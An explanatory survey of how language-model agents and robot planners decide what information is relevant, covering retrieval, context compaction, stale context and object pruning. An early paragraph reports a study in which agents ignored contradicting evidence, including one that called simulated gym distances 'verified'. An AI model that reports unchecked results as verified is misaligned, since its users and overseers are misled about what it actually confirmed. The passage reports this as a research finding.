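A test specific to the frame problem would change a single fact after the agent reads it but before the agent uses it. *EnvOS* (2026) describes such a test design for agents that operate a computer. The system confirms from its logs that the agent has seen the old value, then changes it, sometimes without any message. In control runs, the change is irrelevant to the task, and in another condition the agent sees the changed information again. Comparing these conditions can distinguish an agent that never rechecked the information from one that rechecked it but continued as before.

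The second kind of failure is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 68 of the failed runs it examined, or 72 percent, the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the same problem returned in a different form.

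## How do language-model agents choose what to look at during a long task?

Attention weighs only what is already in the context. A coding agent may have to work on a project with 5,000 files. At 2,000 tokens each, they total ten million tokens, ten times what a million-token context can hold. The agent therefore needs another way to decide which files to open, which to keep in the context, and when to reread one. A robot in a kitchen has the same problem, since much of what could matter is in cupboards it hasn't opened.

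A larger context wouldn't be enough by itself. Theologitis and colleagues put all of *Dracula*, about 220,000 tokens, into the context of the open model Qwen3.5-35B and asked whom Dracula had killed. The model counted only seven of the nine people who died on the ship.

### Finding what to read

One method is retrieval by similarity. Villardar (2025) describes the usual procedure in *Semantic Decomposition and Selective Context Filtering*. A neural network turns each document into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the request, and the program adds the documents whose vectors are closest to the request's vector to the context.

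Text that resembles a request can still be useless for the task. A customer's complaint about paying for shipping resembles the shop's help page on shipping much more than it resembles a settings file with a wrong number in it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) therefore defines relevant files as those the agent needs to read next, not those whose text is closest to the request. *CodeGrep* (2026) found that the task required 37.5 percent of the files returned by a keyword search, 44.5 percent of those returned by embeddings, and 67.7 percent of those returned by a language model trained to search in several steps.

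Most coding agents can also search for themselves. They list folders, search for particular text with a tool such as grep, open files, and use what they find to choose the next search. An agent investigating the complaint might open the shipping code, see a setting mentioned there, and then open the settings file. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with embeddings on 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep generally led to more accurate answers, but accuracy also depended strongly on the harness around the model.

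Grep finds only the words that the agent searches for, so its usefulness depends on how well the model guesses them. In a small test of 30 tasks in *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), agents had to change exactly the files that the correct solution changes. The best of four open configurations did so in 30 percent of tasks and the worst in 3 percent, and the model mattered far more than the search tool. Agents that missed the right files typically chose a wrong file early and kept editing it.

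The agent also has to decide when to stop searching, which is Fodor's "Hamlet's problem" again. *ContextBench* (2026) found that agents that explore broadly find more of the code they need but also more that they don't need, while cautious agents find less of both.

### Making room

An agent's context fills up as it works, because every file it opens and every test it runs adds text. A sliding window keeps the latest text and drops the rest, which amounts to treating recent information as relevant. Another method is to have a language model replace the older part of the record with a summary. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, tried both on 382 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

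| Method | Steps per task | Input tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 41.5 | 1.45 million | 39.9% |
| Sliding window | 40.3 | 1.21 million | 38.0% |
| Summaries | 53.5 | 1.04 million | 39.5% |

Summaries reduced the input by more than a quarter and hardly affected the number of tasks solved, but the agent took 29 percent more steps. It may have had to look up details the summaries left out, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

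A coding agent can at least reopen the file to recover lost details. Losing them is worse when a system answers only from summaries, especially if it wrote them before it knew the question. RAPTOR, one of the nine systems that Theologitis and colleagues tested on *Dracula*, groups similar passages, summarises each group, and then summarises the summaries. When the question came, its summaries no longer included how many people had set sail or which of them had disappeared.

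Other systems keep written notes. MemAgent uses the question to rewrite its notes after each chunk of text, but it does so without access to later chunks, which is how it lost the deaths on the ship. ReadAgent writes a short gist of every page without access to the question, but it can reopen a few pages in full before it answers.

An agent can also delegate parts of the task to other model calls, each with its own context. In a recursive language model, the agent writes programs that split up the documents and call the model on the pieces. Only the results return to the agent, so its own context stays small. This suits tasks with independent parts. But a call that reads only the newspaper has little in its context to show that an unidentified corpse at the helm of a ship is relevant, and the recursive system missed the captain's death.

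### Organising a collection around one question

Theologitis and colleagues think these failures have a common cause, and they take three design principles from Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization:

- What the system extracts should depend on the task.
- The extraction should be "enactive", meaning that what the system learns from one document changes how it reads the others, including those it has already read.
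- The system should choose a structure that fits the task, such as a table for one question and a graph for another.

Their own system, R3Con, follows these principles in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each document twice with the question in mind. The second time, it also gets the first summaries of all the *other* documents, but not the document's own, so an early misreading is less likely to carry over.
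2. From the new summaries, the model designs a structure for the data. For *Dracula*, it chose two groups of deaths, one for the voyage and one for England, with each victim's name, the cause of death and the evidence.
3. It returns to the original documents and fills in the structure, using the summaries to resolve ambiguities.
4. A coding agent receives the summaries and answers the question by running programs on the structured data.

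If D₁, D₂, … are the documents and Rₖ(i) is the summary of document k after round i, the first step is

Rₖ(i) = summary of Dₖ, given the question and every Rⱼ(i−1) with j ≠ k

with empty summaries before the first round. This is a little like attention with documents in place of tokens, because each document's new summary can draw on all the others.

The main comparison used two benchmarks. The questions in CorpusQA are about hundreds of documents at a time, and those in Loong are about papers, financial reports and legal cases.

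| System | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| StructRAG (chooses a structure, then converts each document separately) | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| ReadAgent (gists, then reopens pages) | 37.2% | 24.5% |
| Recursive language model (delegates) | 27.4% | 29.0% |
| RAPTOR (summaries of summaries) | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| A-RAG (agent with keyword and similarity search) | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| MemAgent (notes) | 7.9% | 13.6% |

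Some of the lowest scores are a bit unfair. MemAgent ran on its own older and smaller model. RAPTOR normally divides text into 100-token pieces, which would have required thousands of model calls per question, so Theologitis and colleagues used pieces of about 2,000 tokens. They also made ReadAgent's pages ten times longer for CorpusQA.

R3Con's advantage was largest when an answer depended on several documents. On Loong, it beat the best other system by about 2 points when the evidence was in a single document and by about 9 when the answer required following a chain of evidence.

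Removing the summaries lowered the CorpusQA score from 70.6 to 52.6 percent, and removing the structure instead lowered it to 63.2 percent. Reducing the number of rounds, however, lowered accuracy only slightly. With a single round, no document's summary can benefit from another's, so most of the gain on these benchmarks probably came from summarising with the question in mind rather than from rereading. The *Dracula* question did need the second round, so it is better evidence for rereading. Vervaeke's theory does not specify summaries or tables, so the results are better evidence for the design than for the theory.

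A stronger model can largely make up for the lack of this structure. Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent that received the documents in a folder, scored 70 percent on CorpusQA with Claude Sonnet 5, while R3Con scored 71 percent with the much smaller Qwen model. That difference is too small to be meaningful on about 330 questions, but the whole test cost $1,625 with Claude Code and $439 with R3Con.

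The method has to start over for every new question. The second round also has to process many more tokens as a collection grows. The summaries total about 1 percent of the original text, so for 300 documents containing a million tokens, each call would include 10,000 tokens of summaries, and the whole round would include three million. Theologitis and colleagues acknowledge that something as large as the open web would require a more selective method.

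Oskin takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping the full history without summarising it or using a model to decide what is relevant. The last 8,192 tokens stay in the context as usual, and the system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in main memory. An index lists the unusual words in the earlier text and the sentences that contain them. When a request arrives, the system looks up the request's unusual words and loads the matching sentences into attention before the model processes it. If the model writes another unusual word while answering, the system loads the sentences for that word too, and the model processes the request again.

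This method could find Anna's wedding in two steps if the names are unusual enough to be in the index. "Paul" in the request would retrieve the sentence saying that Anna is his daughter, and if the model then wrote "Anna", that would retrieve the sentence about the wedding. On two-step questions over 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92 of 100 correctly with this method, the same as with full attention. Mistral-7B answered 66 of 100 correctly over 32,000 tokens, compared with 91 with full attention. Both models found a single code hidden in up to a million tokens at least 99 times out of 100.

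The index takes little compute and works for any question, but like long-distance attention in Oskin's models, it relies on a shared word. Nobody in the ship's log calls the thin stranger Dracula, so looking up "Dracula" wouldn't find him there. R3Con can make that connection because it reads every document in light of the question, which is also why it takes much more compute.

### A colleague changes a file

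A source can also change after an agent has read it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale if it is still in the agent's context but rereading the source would give a different result. Their example is an online shop with free shipping for orders of at least 100. An agent reads this number in the settings, and then somebody lowers it to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly answers that the order doesn't qualify.

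Suppose the agent is also fixing a bug. A customer with an order of exactly 100 had to pay for shipping because the code checks whether the total is *more than* the free-shipping threshold, when it should check whether the total is *at least* the threshold. The agent has opened eight files, run the tests and made a plan when a colleague lowers the threshold to 50.

| What the agent has in its context | After the colleague's change |
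|---|---|
| The code has "more than" where it should have "at least" | Still true |
| The threshold is 100 | False |
| An order of 60 pays for shipping | False |
| Plan: add a test that an order of 99 pays for shipping | The test will fail |
| All existing tests passed | True of the earlier run, but perhaps not of a new one |

If the agent tried to edit the line with the threshold, the edit would fail because the text it meant to replace would be gone. But the fault is in another file, which nobody has changed, so the agent fixes it without trouble. It sees no sign of the colleague's change until its new test fails. Even then, it may misread the failure and set the threshold back to 100, undoing the colleague's work. Without the new test, it might never look at the settings again.

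The agent could check for changes in several ways, at very different costs:

- Rereading the whole project would take ten million tokens at every step.
- Rereading the eight files it has opened would take 16,000 tokens per step, or 640,000 over 40 steps.
- The harness could store a short fingerprint of each file the agent opens and compare the fingerprints before each step. This takes milliseconds and no tokens, and the agent then rereads only the changed file, which takes 2,000 tokens.

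*TomasuLLM* (2026) uses a check of this kind. It speeds up agents by running some of their likely next actions early, and it records the version of every file those actions read. If a file's version has changed by the time the agent needs an action's result, the system discards the result and runs the action again.

An agent can save tokens by refreshing every file it has opened, if the new copies replace the old ones. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that does this because ordinary agents keep each old copy in the record and add another when they reread a file. With Claude Sonnet 4, 26 percent of file reads were repeats. The new agent refreshed three to eight files per step on average and used 9 to 50 percent fewer input tokens per task, depending on the model and benchmark. It solved about as many tasks as ordinary agents did. Zheng and colleagues expect the method to help when a person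 edits the same files, but they didn't test that.

Replacing the old copy also removes an outdated value that the model might otherwise use. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that even frontier models sometimes answer with an old value when the new one is also in the context, although current models handle simple overwriting well in tests with program variables. When open models answered with the old value, their attention had drifted to the old values, but the researchers could still read the new one from the models' internal activity.

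Liu and colleagues compared a warning with a replacement. In 40 tasks, an agent read a false statement in a file, and the system then corrected the file without telling it. These are the numbers of right answers:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Warning that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the exact changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
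| System replaces or removes the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The warning worked if the agent acted on it. After a warning, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reread the file, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it didn't. The perfect scores in the last row are partly due to the set-up, in which every change went through a tool that the system monitored.

Replacing the text corrects only one row of the shop example. Liu and colleagues note that their system doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that depend on stale text, so the agent's context would contain both the new threshold and a plan that assumes the old one. This is the ramification problem again. A planning program can recompute derived facts because a programmer wrote down what they depend on, but nobody has recorded which of the agent's conclusions depended on the number 100.

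Written notes become outdated in the same way. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a large software project with written specifications for its agents. One specification still referred to an old way of storing characters' combat statistics, so an agent connected the damage calculation to code that should no longer have been in use. The result looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake. The project now has a program that warns the agent when source files have changed but the notes about them haven't. The program relies on a list of which notes belong to which files.

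Fingerprints also can't help with files the agent has never opened. If the colleague adds a new file with a second rule about shipping, every recorded fingerprint still matches, so the agent has to think to look for new files.

### Objects that a robot can ignore

A robot's planning program usually starts with a complete list of objects, but considering them all can take far too long. *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (2020) introduced PLOI, in which a neural network scores how likely the plan is to need each object. The planner considers only objects that score above a threshold. If it finds no plan, it lowers the threshold and tries again. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) points out that this never permanently rules out a solution, because the planner will eventually include every object, but that each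 failed attempt takes time.

Leaving out a single necessary object can make a task impossible. Flax, a later planner described in *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025), deals with this by also solving an easier version of the task with some rules relaxed. The objects in that rough plan are probably important, so Flax adds back any that were left out.

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (Du, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in how these networks learn. They train on plans for the complete task, but then have to work with a reduced list of objects that contains their own mistakes. Du and colleagues instead trained their network on plans that the planner found within the reduced lists. When the planner gets stuck, it tries three remedies at once: adding the objects from a rough plan, starting over from the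 rough plan, and going back to a smaller list and adding objects one at a time.

In the hardest test, a robot had to clear its way through a maze with about 360 objects, including locations, within 40 seconds. A standard planner, which considers everything, solved none of the mazes. PLOI failed in 53 percent of them, Flax in 39 percent and the new method in 7 percent. The new method did much worse on puzzles where the robot can push boxes but not pull them, failing in 35 percent on average. Nearly all the objects in those puzzles look alike, and one bad push can make the goal unreachable.

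These networks need training for each kind of task. *LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a general model, GPT-4o, to identify which objects on a cluttered table matter. It can leave out an object or treat several as one, such as a tray and the things on it. If the robot fails, LENS sends GPT-4o a report of the failure and queries it again. In a simulated task of pushing one object to a target, a controller that considered all seven objects took over 4,000 seconds. With LENS, it took about 40 to 135 seconds, regardless of the number of objects. Distance alone was a worse guide to relevance, because the object blocking the way could be further away than several harmless ones.

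LENS also helped a robot whose actions come directly from a neural network, by painting irrelevant objects out of the camera image. In simulation, clutter had lowered the robot's success rate from 85 to 50 percent, and the edited images raised it to 69 percent. Removing objects can also do harm. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) found that hiding confusing objects prevented a collapse in performance, but that robots were slightly better at putting a carrot on a plate with a moderate amount of clutter present. This is probably because their training images were full of objects.

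*An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (Sakçak and Verdoja, 2026) defines when a reduced model of a scene is good enough. Each action must have one definite outcome in the reduced model, and any plan that works there must also work in the full scene. A model of R1's room that left out the bomb would fail the second condition, because pulling out the wagon would save the battery in the model but not in the room.

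PLOI and LENS would have trouble detecting this in time, since both reconsider omitted objects only after something has gone wrong. The planner adds more objects when the reduced model lacks one the robot needs and no plan can be found, but it would find a plan immediately without the bomb. LENS has a partial safeguard, because its planning tests keep dropped objects in the model as fixed obstacles, which would keep R1 from bumping into the bomb. But unless GPT-4o had merged the bomb with the wagon, the modeled bomb would stay in place while the wagon rolled out of the room.
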